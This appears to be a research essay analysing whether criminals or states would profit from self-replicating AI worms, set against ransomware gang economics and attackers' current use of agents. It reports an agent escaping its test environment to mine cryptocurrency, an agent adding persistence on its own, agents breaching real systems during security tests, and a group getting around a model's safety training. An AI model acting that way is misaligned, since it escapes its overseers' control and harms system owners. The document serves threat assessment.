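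An AI worm could spread across machines that differ from one another. This would help inside a company, where every server may have a different weakness, but it would make almost no difference against a million cameras with the same password, because a much simpler program can already infect them.

The AI worm is also far more expensive to run. In the Toronto experiment, each graphics processor supported about 1.5 infections a day, so one infection used about 16 hours of processor time. At an illustrative rent of $1 an hour, each infection would cost $16, around 20 times what TeamTNT earned per machine. Stealing the processor does not remove this cost, because the thief gives up the money the processor could otherwise have earned. Until planning an attack becomes much cheaper, an AI worm makes commercial sense only if the average infected machine is worth tens of dollars to the attacker,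 as a developer's computer or a server with its own graphics chips might be.

It could earn money from those machines without negotiation, by stealing keys or selling computing time. But TeamPCP's half a million credentials and modest income suggest that criminals already steal more credentials than they can use, and that spreading faster would only add to the surplus. An AI agent might help by sorting the stolen credentials, which it could do without copying itself.

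An AI worm that runs its own model could keep spreading without a command server. But its owner would still need a channel through which the copies send back stolen keys or receive customers' orders, and the police could seize that channel as they seized Aisuru's. Only mining avoids this problem, because mining software can send its earnings to a wallet without instructions from its owner. The machines worth infecting are also better guarded than a television box, and a company that owns expensive graphics chips is likely to notice when someone else is using them.

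## Why do ransomware gangs run targeted attacks instead of worms?

Ransomware gangs make tens of thousands of dollars from the average victim by bargaining with one organisation at a time. The WannaCry worm's operators demanded money from every machine it infected in 2017 and made about one dollar per machine. Mirai's creators made roughly as much per machine from click fraud, as did TeamTNT from cryptocurrency mining. A worm would mainly save on getting into networks, which is already one of a gang's smallest costs.

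### From a way in to a payout

Ransomware gangs often buy their way into a company from access brokers, criminals who break in and sell the access. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reports in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Administrator rights over a large company still cost much more. Chainalysis estimates that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransomware gangs received 58 times as much.

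Other gangs trick employees into letting them in. Silent Ransom Group phones staff at law firms while posing as IT support, and some of its members have walked into offices dressed as technicians and copied files from the firms' computers. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, describes both methods in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

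Ransomware attackers often rent the software from its developers, who maintain it and a website for negotiations and leaks, and typically keep about a fifth of each ransom. The attacker, called an affiliate, gets the rest. Affiliates can move to another developer when the police shut one down, and some work alone. In the third quarter of 2026, no gang accounted for more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases.

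Once inside, the attackers move from machine to machine by hand. Coveware saw this in 76 percent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and the attackers mostly used the same remote-access tools as the victim's administrators. The attackers want an account that controls every Windows machine on the network, because it lets them install ransomware everywhere at once. Before installing it, they copy out files so they can still threaten to publish them if the victim restores its systems from backups.

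The attackers then set a price, commonly after looking up the victim's revenue and searching its files for an insurance policy. The security company Sophos (2026) found that they demand more when they control a system that is hard to repair. It also found that the median demand had fallen to $698,000 from $1.3 million a year earlier. The two sides bargain in a private chat, often for days or weeks, while the gang sets deadlines and offers discounts. Some gangs also contact the victim's employees and customers.

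Victims pay the ransom in cryptocurrency. Anyone can follow a bitcoin payment on the public ledger, so the gang has to pass the money through services that hide its origin before exchanging it for cash. Chainalysis can recognise some gangs by how they launder money, and can spot affiliates who work for several gangs.

### How much victims pay

Gangs received about $820 million in 2025, 8 percent less than in 2024, according to Chainalysis, which expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more wallets. The number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50 percent in 2025 and has kept rising since. The security firm Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

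Chainalysis puts the share of ransomware victims who paid at 28 percent for 2025, down from 78.9 percent in 2022, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. In the most recent quarter, nearly 80 percent of incidents ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The security firm GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations that quarter, and about six of the victims paid, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026).

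| Source | Period | Whom it counts | Share who paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Wallets linked to gangs, and victims that gangs claim | 28% | Median $59,556 |
| Coveware | April–June 2026 | Its own clients | Record low | Median $150,000, average $1,880,612 |
| Coveware | July–September 2026 | Its own clients | Just over 20% | Median $400,000, average $1,025,278 |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | July–September 2026 | Its own clients | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
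| Sophos | 2026 survey | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% | Not given |

Coveware's averages swing widely because a few law firms paid Silent Ransom Group very large sums in the spring. The Chainalysis median is much lower, probably because it includes small businesses that never hire a negotiator. Chainalysis's estimate of the share of victims who pay is also uncertain, since some gangs pad their websites with old victims or other gangs' victims.

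The Sophos figure covers only the 56 percent of attacks in which the gang managed to encrypt data, which may be why it looks like an outlier. If no other victims paid, 27 percent of all victims did, close to the Chainalysis figure. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports Proofpoint's finding that 54 percent of victims worldwide pay, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures.

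### Comparing a gang with a worm

A gang's expected profit over a year is roughly:

expected profit = N × s × R − N × c − F − q × L

N is the number of victims, s is the share who pay, and R is the average ransom. The labour cost per victim, c, covers the break-in and the bargaining. F is the fixed cost of tools and exploits. The last term is the expected punishment, where q is the chance that the authorities shut the gang down and L is what its members would lose. More victims usually raise q, because they give investigators more evidence and more governments a reason to act.

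Suppose a targeted gang attacks 300 organisations a year and, in line with GuidePoint's figures, 21 percent of them pay an average of $321,000. The gang then collects about $67,000 per victim. Dividing $820 million in ransom payments by a year of victims at Check Point's latest rate gives a similar figure, $72,000. This is probably too high, because gangs mostly list the victims who refuse to pay, so the count misses many who pay.

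The remaining inputs for the gang are guesses. Each attack takes 200 hours of work at $50 an hour, tools cost $1 million a year, and the gang has a 10 percent chance of losing a business worth $20 million.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm took in $250,000 from about 230,000 machines, or $1.09 each. Press reports valued the ransom wallets at about $140,000, or 61 cents per machine, when someone emptied them in August 2017. Every victim faced the same ransom demand of $300, rising to $600, so the attackers needed no negotiators. The exploit, EternalBlue, was free. The fixed cost in the table is one year of a skilled programmer's time, the least that Halstead and Righetti think building WannaCry took. The 80 percent chance of punishment is another guess, and it is for a criminal gang rather than for North Korea.

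| Term | Targeted gang | Worm like WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| Victims (N) | 300 organisations | 230,000 machines |
| Ransoms (N × s × R) | $20.2 million | $0.25 million |
| Labour (N × c) | $3 million | None |
| Fixed cost (F) | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected punishment (q × L) | $2 million | $16 million |
| Expected profit | $14.2 million | About −$16 million |

The gang comes out ahead even without the guesses about punishment. If nobody ever caught either group, the gang would make $16.2 million and the worm's operators would make $50,000. To match the gang, the worm would have to earn $71 per machine, 65 times as much as WannaCry did. At $300 each, about a quarter of all victims would have to pay, compared with around one in 700 for WannaCry.

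WannaCry earned less than a worm could because it was badly run. A researcher halted it within hours. Its makers could not easily tell who had paid, since most victims sent money to the same few addresses, and word spread that paying did not bring files back. Halstead and Righetti agree that a version without these errors would have made more, but even ten times as much would have been only $2.5 million.

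A worm's maker could also demand one ransom per organisation instead of one per machine, since many of the infected computers would belong to companies that can afford large ransoms. But someone would have to negotiate with each company. Suppose a worm hits 5,000 organisations and each negotiation takes 40 hours. The total is 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people. A gang of ten could handle about 500 negotiations in a year, and by then most of the other victims would have rebuilt their systems. The gang would earn little from those 4,500 victims, but attacking them would still draw a lot of police attention.

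The gap could also close if fewer victims paid targeted gangs. Under the guesses above, a targeted gang breaks even when about 6 percent of its victims pay. Recent payment rates are still well above that. A gang whose income collapsed would have less to lose from a risky experiment.

### CL0P's mass campaigns

One gang, CL0P, has tried mass extortion without a worm. It buys or finds a zero-day in software that companies use to transfer or store files, steals data from as many of those companies as it can before anyone notices, and demands payment from each one. Coveware tracked the results of five of these campaigns in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

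The first, in 2021, hit more than 100 users of a product called Accellion, and Coveware estimates that close to 25 percent of them paid. Early in 2023 CL0P attacked 100 to 150 organisations through GoAnywhere, and close to 20 percent paid. A few months later it reached between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations through MOVEit, and about 2.5 percent, or 50 to 75 of them, paid. That was roughly 20 times as many victims as in the GoAnywhere campaign but only two or three times as many payers. In 2024 CL0P hit several hundred more through Cleo, and none of the victims Coveware dealt with paid. The 2025 campaign, against users of Oracle's business software, did little better.

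Coveware says victims became less willing to pay because they had learned that paying does not remove the legal duty to report a breach, and that gangs often keep the data anyway. When police took over the servers of the LockBit gang in 2024, they found files that victims had paid to have deleted. Both reasons apply to data theft of any size, so the explanation is not specific to wide attacks. In the second quarter of 2026 only 15 percent of Coveware's clients paid when the gang had stolen data without encrypting anything.

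A gang that released a file-encrypting worm could make a stronger threat than CL0P did, but it would have the same shortage of negotiators. Its victims could also share information with each other. One flaw in the worm's encryption would let all of them recover their files without paying, while a targeted gang that made the same mistake would lose fewer victims.

Some gangs compromise between volume and targeting. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how Akira used a single vulnerability to attack mid-sized companies in record numbers. Akira demands less than gangs that pursue large companies, but an unusually high share of its victims pay. Its affiliates still choose which networks to encrypt, and they bargain with each victim.

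### Too much attention

Attacking even one victim can draw too much attention to a gang. On 7 May 2021, an affiliate of the DarkSide gang encrypted computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin. DarkSide apologised for the disruption and promised to check its affiliates' targets in future, but within a week it told the affiliates that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. Several criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware. In June, US officials recovered more than half of the bitcoin.

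The Colonial attack cost DarkSide a business that was taking in about $10 million a month. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic traced about $90 million in ransoms to the gang from 47 victims over roughly nine months. The attack also left Russian hackers with less protection. Halstead and Righetti note that Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals but made arrests after this attack caused a diplomatic incident. In January 2022 an American official said that one of the people Russia had just detained was responsible for the attack.

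Other gangs took precautions. BlackMatter, which appeared two months after DarkSide closed and was probably its successor, announced that it would not attack hospitals, pipelines or power plants. LockBit prohibited its affiliates from encrypting files at institutions where that could kill people, and its program did not run on computers set to Russian. When an affiliate encrypted systems at a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free key and said it had expelled the affiliate.

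Gangs adopt these rules out of self-interest and often break them. In 2025, claimed attacks on critical infrastructure, logistics and government rose by 45 to 56 percent, about as fast as attacks in general. BlackMatter closed within months, citing pressure from the authorities, and its members probably started again under another name. DarkSide's developers may therefore have lost only a few months and some money.

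CL0P is also evidence that a gang can survive having thousands of victims. After the MOVEit attacks, the US government offered a $10 million reward for information linking the gang to a foreign government, but CL0P returned the following year. It had stolen data but left the victims' systems running. The chance of punishment seems to depend more on disruption than on the number of victims, so a worm that encrypts or destroys data would be much riskier for a gang than one that steals quietly. An encrypting or destructive worm could also reach a hospital or a Russian company before anyone checked the gang's list of forbidden targets.

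### Automation inside one network

Criminals do accept self-spreading ransomware when it stays inside one victim's network. From 2021, affiliates could run LockBit on the server that manages a company's Windows computers, and the ransomware would change the server's settings so that every computer installed it. Early that year, France's cybersecurity agency found a version of the Ryuk ransomware that copied itself to any Windows machine it could reach, using a privileged account the attackers had already captured. It also woke computers that were asleep. It did not check whether a machine already had a copy, so it could infect the same one repeatedly, a milder form of the mistake that brought down many machines in 1988.

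In the formula, this kind of automation reduces the labour per victim, c, without raising the number of victims, N. The gang has already picked the victim, estimated what it can pay and stolen its files. The automation generally can't spread beyond that company's network, because the stolen account works only there. An affiliate can also choose when to start, usually at night or on a weekend.

An AI worm could be useful to a gang in the same way. Guan and colleagues' prototype did not need a single account with access to every machine, which could help against a company whose administrators guard their accounts well. But it took days to spread, and a gang that already has such an account can encrypt the whole network in hours. The gang would also be less sure of keeping the worm inside the victim's network, since an agent that looks for new ways into machines might find a connection to a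 supplier or customer. The gang would have to limit it to a list of addresses that the agent could not change.

### Which costs AI reduces

AI could reduce the work of negotiating, choosing victims and tailoring demands. This would help gangs that use worms more than gangs that run targeted attacks, because a worm produces too many victims for people to deal with.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a simpler version of the profit formula, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. They argue that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on everyone. A model that reads each victim's files could let them tailor attacks to many victims.

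They tested this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 percent of the items it flagged were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 percent of the items it flagged were correct. Without human help, a model also discovered that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Processing all the emails with a language model cost between $60 and $100, or at most 67 cents per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional tool. These are early 2025 prices, and the researchers expected them to fall.

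Reading a victim's files at a cost of 67 cents would have used up more than half of what WannaCry earned per machine, but that cost is trivial next to the $67,000 a gang can expect from a company. Cheap file reading therefore helps targeted gangs first. It would help a worm only if it also raised the income per machine well above a dollar.

Some of this has already happened outside the laboratory. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to extort at least 17 organisations, and that the model had analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Chainalysis notes that researchers saw ransomware groups trying out AI negotiators in mid-2025. The incident response firm Arete has also seen gangs analysing stolen data to make more specific threats, though it does not say whether the gangs used AI.

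*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a small program on the victim's machine queries an open-weight model over the internet. The model writes the malicious code on the spot and composes a personalized ransom demand. The researchers assumed the machine was already infected, so the prototype does nothing to spread. Criminals, however, were using AI mainly for phishing emails and researching targets, rather than in the ransomware itself, Proofpoint found in July 2026.

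If AI made negotiation almost free, a gang could bargain with thousands of victims at once and profit from small ones. Suppose a small business has a 5 percent chance of paying $5,000, for an expected ransom of $250. Forty hours of human negotiation at $50 an hour would cost $2,000, while a chatbot might cost a few dollars. A worm that reached 100,000 such businesses could in theory bring in $25 million, more than the targeted gang in the table makes.

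That estimate assumes that victims would negotiate. Most of the organisations that CL0P's imitators attacked in 2024 and 2025 never did, on their lawyers' advice, so an AI negotiator would have had nobody to talk to. Small businesses without lawyers or good backups may be easier to pressure, especially if the worm has encrypted their files. But 100,000 businesses losing their files in the same month would be far more disruptive than the Colonial Pipeline attack, and AI would not reduce the police response. A gang could instead use the same chatbot on a few thousand small businesses, buying access to each for a few hundred dollars, but that would cost too much if it earned only $250 per victim. It would need cheaper access or larger victims, and brokers already sell plenty of access to larger organisations.

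## Would self-replication add anything to the AI agents criminals already use?

An attacker can run thousands of AI agents from one server and point each at a different company, without any agent copying itself. If the agents copied themselves onto other computers, the attacker would save the rent on the server's chips, and the attack would continue if somebody shut the server down. For most criminals, those gains currently don't justify the extra attention a worm attracts. That could change where powerful chips are common, or if hosting companies stopped renting computers to people they can't identify.

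### What attackers do with agents now

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got around the safety training of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to scout networks, write exploits, collect passwords, move between machines and copy out data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people stepped in at four to six points in each campaign to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, allow the use of stolen passwords deeper in the network, and decide which data to take.

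A worm would have to make those decisions itself. The spies delegated nearly all the work but could still abandon a worthless or dangerous target, and a few approvals per campaign can't have slowed them much.

In May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported finding malware that generates its own commands while it runs, according to The Hacker News. The group also found what it believes is the first zero-day exploit developed with AI's help, in a script belonging to criminals who planned to attack many targets at once. Sysdig documented an attacker who broke into a public server running Marimo and then used an AI agent for the next steps.

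The wave of AI attacks that officials feared had not arrived by September 2026. Software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

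Most attention has gone to Artex, one of several programs that use AI agents to attack networks. Security professionals originally designed such programs to test defences. Attackers reportedly used Artex to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five other such programs. Attackers run these programs on cheap open-weight models, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

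The agency found that these agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. It said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

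All of this growth came from agents that people launched and directed. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. An attacker with that ability can already expand their operations without releasing a self-propagating agent.

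### Has anyone found an AI worm in a real attack?

Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found only AI worms that researchers had built, and none outside a laboratory.

Attackers already have the separate parts of a self-propagating AI agent. The Shai-Hulud worm copies itself through the npm registry, but it uses the same method to break in each time. The malware that Google described writes its commands as it runs, and programs like Artex choose their attacks but run from the attacker's own computers. Nobody is known to have combined these abilities in a working criminal worm.

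Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems by accident during security tests, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, Martin reported. These incidents show that agents can find ordinary weaknesses on machines that nobody had prepared for them. The Toronto experiment did not test this ability.

The lack of sightings is stronger evidence against worms that carry their own model than against worms that query a model elsewhere. A worm that carries its own model has to install many gigabytes of files on its victims and run their graphics chips hard, so at least a few victims would probably have noticed. A worm that queries a model elsewhere leaves much less behind, and an investigator who sees only one company's logs might mistake it for a human attacker or for an agent that someone was directing. Attackers have also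 had little time, since Guan and colleagues published their results in June and the NCSC dates the rise in agent attacks to September.

### Scale without copies

A criminal who wants to attack more companies can start more agents. Each agent probes a target over the internet and, once it gets in, leaves a small program there to relay its commands. The agent can then use that program to attack other machines on the victim's network while the language model stays on the attacker's server.

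Guan and colleagues describe two research systems that use agents across whole networks in this way. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments after its developers reorganised it around the usual stages of an attack. ARTEMIS, which starts extra agents as it needs them, did better than nine of ten professional testers on a real company's network. Both systems used models hosted by AI companies, and neither copied itself onto the machines it entered. Both teams concluded that long operations across many machines need a command server.

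These results weaken one of the main arguments for the importance of AI worms. Guan and colleagues argue that AI worms let attackers attack many targets while tailoring the attack to each one. But the language model does the tailoring, and it does so equally well from a server.

The Toronto experiment suggests roughly what an attack from a server would cost. Each trial had about 336 processor-hours available and, at the worm's 44 percent success rate, about 52 break-in attempts. That comes to 6.4 processor-hours per attempt, or $6.40 at an illustrative rent of $1 per processor-hour. The true cost is probably lower, since the processors may have been idle at times.

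At that price, an attacker making 1,000 attempts a day would need about 270 processors and pay $6,400 a day. A worm would need to capture the same number of chips. At the Toronto rate of about one working chip for every ten infections, it would have to infect about 2,600 machines, or 39,000 if one machine in 100 had a suitable chip. Unlike an attacker with a server, who can work at full scale on the first day, a worm reaches that scale only after it has grown large enough to attract attention.

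### What copying would add

The most obvious benefit of self-replication is free computing power, but criminals can steal that without a worm. An attacker who breaks into a server with powerful chips can run a language model there and use it to plan attacks and direct agents anywhere, while keeping control over which targets they attack. Criminals can also use stolen access to a commercial model, which the illegal resellers the NCSC mentioned already supply.

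A worm that carries its own model also doesn't depend on an AI company that could cut it off. But an attacker can get the same protection by running an open-weight model on a rented server. The hosting company could disconnect the server if it found out what its customer was doing, but the attacker could then rent another one elsewhere.

Copying protects better against takedowns. Almost four weeks after police seized its central machinery, the Aisuru botnet was still attacking at only a third of its former rate. A worm whose copies could each plan for themselves would have kept operating without that machinery.

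The value of that protection depends on how often takedowns happen. Suppose a criminal operation earns $10,000 a month, and the police interrupt it for two months once every two years. Each takedown costs it $20,000, so perfect protection would be worth about $830 a month, or 8 percent of income. In practice it would be worth less, because a worm can't protect its owner from arrest. If the owner goes to prison, the worm may keep harming other people, but it is no use to the owner unless it can pay someone on the outside.

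Attackers also have easier ways to survive a takedown than self-replication, such as the Ethereum lookup that Aisuru's operators adopted afterwards. This protects the connection to infected machines and leaves the attacker in control of them.

Copies inside a network could also keep working after the network's owner cuts the internet connection. This could help someone who wants to destroy data, but it is less useful to a criminal who needs to get stolen files out.

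### What copying would cost

An attacker who runs agents from a server can use the best model available and switch whenever a better one appears. A worm has to use a model that fits on its victims' hardware, and its copies keep that model unless they have a way to fetch a new one.

The difference in ability is probably large. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Every machine the Toronto worm attacked had at least one planted weakness, but it still struggled with some types. It succeeded in 72 percent of its attempts to gain higher privileges on Linux machines and in 63 percent of attacks on network services. Its success rates were between 34 and 49 percent for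 attacking web applications, gaining higher privileges on Windows and defeating password protection. The worm's poor results on Windows would be a particular problem for ransomware gangs, because they usually need control of a company's Windows machines.

A worm is also noisier than the agents the NCSC already finds easy to detect, because it has to move a large model between machines and run it on the victim's chips. If it steals data, it still needs a channel that the police could seize.

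Every infection also exposes the attacker's tools, the most valuable of which is probably the harness, the program around the model. If the harness stays on the attacker's server, victims see only the commands it sends. A worm puts the whole harness on every machine it infects, including its prompts, tools and notes on software flaws. Encrypting those files would slow defenders down, but the worm has to decrypt them to run.

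Rivals could copy the tools, as an imitator did with Shai-Hulud, as easily as defenders could study them. A gang that had spent months building a good harness would be giving it to competitors who want the same victims.

The operator could also lose control of the copies. Guan and colleagues left out features that would help the worm stay on a machine, but ReversingLabs noted that in at least one case the agent worked out on its own that it could use the target's features to keep its copy running. This behavior helps an operator who wants the worm to survive but hinders one who wants to leave a network quietly.

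### When would copying pay?

Criminals can use agents to break into a company or buy access from a broker. At $6.40 an attempt and a 44 percent success rate, a break-in by agents costs about $14.50, while brokers charged an average of $439 for access to a company early in 2026. This comparison overstates the savings from using agents, because all the Toronto machines were vulnerable and a broker usually sells access to a whole network. If only one machine in 30 were vulnerable, a break-in would cost about as much as buying access. If a larger share were vulnerable, agents would be cheaper, whether or not they copied themselves.

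Copying pays only if it saves more than it puts at risk. In terms of the profit formula for ransomware gangs, a worm lowers fixed costs but raises the chance of punishment. The condition is:

S > Δq × L

S is the rent the worm saves, Δq is the extra chance that the authorities shut the operation down because the agents copied themselves, and L is what the criminals would lose in a shutdown. For a campaign of 1,000 attempts at $6.40 each, S would be at most $6,400.

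| What the criminals stand to lose (L) | Extra risk that cancels a $6,400 saving |
|---|---|
| $20,000, what TeamPCP's spokesman said he had made | 32 percentage points |
| $180,000, what Mirai's creators made from click fraud | 3.6 percentage points |
| $20 million, the assumed value of a targeted ransomware gang | 0.03 percentage points |

For the ransomware gang, even a tiny extra risk outweighs the saving. Someone who has made $20,000 in total could accept considerable risk to avoid paying rent, especially if they underestimate the police, as many young operators seem to. The table leaves out the value of surviving a takedown, which would raise S, and the value of the stolen harness, which would raise L.

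A much bigger campaign doesn't help the gang. The gang would save $640,000 over 100,000 attempts, enough to justify about 3 percentage points of extra risk. But at the Toronto rates, those attempts would infect about 39,000 machines. The DarkSide gang had to close after an attack on one pipeline company, so an outbreak that size would probably add far more than 3 points.

### Does a new infection cost nothing?

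Guan and colleagues claim that one more infection costs nothing. This is true of the attacker's bills once the worm has captured enough chips to sustain itself.

Getting to that point would take about ten infections, which would cost around $160 in rent at the Toronto rate of about 16.5 processor-hours per infection. If one machine in 100 had a suitable chip, it would take about 145 infections and cost $2,400. Both sums are small for a gang, but the second exceeds a hobbyist's budget in Halstead and Righetti's classification.

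The worm also has to replace the chips that defenders take back. One chip would need almost a week to capture a replacement in a network like the Toronto one, and more than three months in a network where one machine in 100 is suitable. If defenders clean machines faster than the worm can replace them, it runs out of free computing power and the attacker has to start paying again.

The attacker also gives up what the stolen chips could otherwise earn. If that is 50 cents an hour, half the illustrative rent, each new infection costs about $8 in lost income.

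The risk of detection can cost much more than that. Suppose a worm controls ten chips, each of which would earn $12 a day for another 30 days, or $360 in total. Suppose also that one attempt in 100 raises an alarm, which is a guess, since the Toronto network had no defenders. Each new infection takes about 2.6 attempts. If the chips belong to ten different companies and the worm loses one chip per alarm, the expected loss is about $9 per infection. If one company owns all ten and cleans them together, an alarm loses the worm $3,600, and the expected loss is about $94 per infection.

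On the other side, a new infection might capture another chip. The table compares the expected gain with the costs.

| Per new infection | Toronto mix of machines | One suitable machine in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of captured chips | $36 | $2 |
| Income lost while planning the attack | $8 | $8 |
| Expected loss if an alarm costs one chip | $9 | $9 |
| Result | $19 gain | $15 loss |
| Expected loss if an alarm costs ten chips | $94 | $94 |
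| Result | $66 loss | $100 loss |

So the worm makes money for its owner only where suitable chips are common and detecting one infection doesn't lead defenders to the others. Those conditions rarely occur together, because chips are most common inside organisations that run AI systems, where many of them have the same owner and administrators.

The figures count only the income from chips. A valuable password or key on an infected machine could make that infection worth thousands of dollars. But an agent on a server could steal the same key, so this is a reason to break into the machine, not to leave a copy there.

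The zero-cost claim is more accurate for an attacker who doesn't care about income or getting caught. They lose nothing by using a stolen chip to spread the worm instead of renting the chip out, and they have no business to put at risk if the worm attracts attention.

### Cheaper AI and tighter access

Falling prices make agents more attractive to criminals but reduce one reason to let them copy themselves. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, 1,000 attempts would cost $640, and a worm could save at most that amount. The extra risk a criminal could justify would also fall to a tenth of the figures above, but police would have as much reason as before to pursue a large outbreak.

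Prices can also fall because smaller models become able to do the same work. That helps a worm more, since more of its victims would have hardware good enough to run the model. It would capture useful chips sooner, replace lost ones faster and sacrifice less by carrying its own model. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which eight hours of computing on a data-centre chip improved a 32-billion-parameter model's hacking performance by over 40 percent. An attacker could make that improvement before releasing the worm, without waiting for the model's developer.

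Criminals who can still rent chips easily would probably gain more from cheaper rent at the moment than from a self-sufficient worm. They can use cheaper rent immediately, whereas the worm also needs a reliable harness and victims with the right hardware. The worm would become more useful if a capable model could run on an ordinary office computer, because it would no longer depend on scarce chips, but it would be just as noisy and hard to control.

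Tighter access rules could make attackers more or less likely to use self-replicating agents, depending on what the rules restrict. AI companies can ban accounts, refuse requests and watch for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic has updated Claude's automatic filters to look for the most dangerous users it found in its study of banned accounts. Experts and forecasters surveyed by Halstead and Righetti thought such safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, since more skilled ones could get around them.

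An attacker who loses access to a commercial model can use an open-weight model on a rented server. This removes part of the server's advantage over a worm, because both would then depend on downloadable models. But the server could still run larger models and would be easier to control, so rules for AI companies alone give criminals little reason to release a worm.

Rules for companies that rent out chips would matter more. If those companies had to identify their customers and look for attacks, criminals would have more reason to steal chips. Most could still run agents on the stolen chips from a fixed place. A worm would become attractive if owners kept finding and cleaning those chips, because it can look for replacements without its operator's help. Such rules could make attacks harder overall but make worms more attractive to the remaining criminals.

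### Who expects criminal AI worms soon?

Igor Lasic, a senior vice president at the security company ReversingLabs, expects attackers to look for poorly protected computers that already run language models and turn them into "on-site malware operators" that adapt to their surroundings. The AI research newsletter Import AI took the Toronto result as a sign that people may have to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. Guan and colleagues call the threat a present capability and expect cheaper, better models to make it more serious.

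Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thinks criminals are more likely to use agents to speed up familiar attacks. He told Live Science that self-replication was probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws, though he called it a warning about where those threats are heading. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, said the new development was how fast the success rates were rising. The attacks the NCSC has seen since September used old weaknesses, which supports Watkins's view so far. The agency also thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

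These views conflict less than they seem to. Lasic's prediction would come true if criminals captured language models and directed them from outside, without letting them copy themselves, and Watkins's prediction covers such attacks too. The remaining disagreement is about whether criminals will give up control in return for free computing power and protection from takedowns, and few of the people quoted address that choice directly.

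Cryptocurrency mining is the most likely exception, because a mining worm doesn't need negotiators or a channel for stolen data. Agents can also set up mining software with little help. In December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science.

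A mining worm that plans its attacks using stolen chips takes up computing power that could otherwise earn money. Its operator could avoid most of this loss by using a conventional program to attack the many servers that share the same insecure setting, and an AI agent only where that program fails and the chips are valuable. A criminal with little to lose might well build such a worm.

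## Why have states released worms, and would an AI worm suit them?

States have less to fear from releasing a worm than criminals do, because their own police will not arrest the people responsible and most of their operations do not have to make money. But analysts have tied only a few large worms to governments. The best known are Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya, and none seems to have gone entirely as its makers planned.

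### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's makers wanted to sabotage Iran's Natanz plant by damaging its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so Stuxnet spread through USB sticks and local networks. When it reached the right equipment, it reprogrammed the small industrial computers that ran the machinery. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) also describes the worm's zero-day exploits, the software that hid its changes to those computers, and how its copies updated one another.

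Stuxnet's makers limited both its damage and its spread. It did little harm to computers that did not control the right equipment. An infected USB stick could pass it to only three computers, and the makers programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. The earliest known version spread only through project files for Siemens engineering software. Later versions had Windows exploits and more ways to spread, perhaps because the makers had lost their direct route to the plant's staff.

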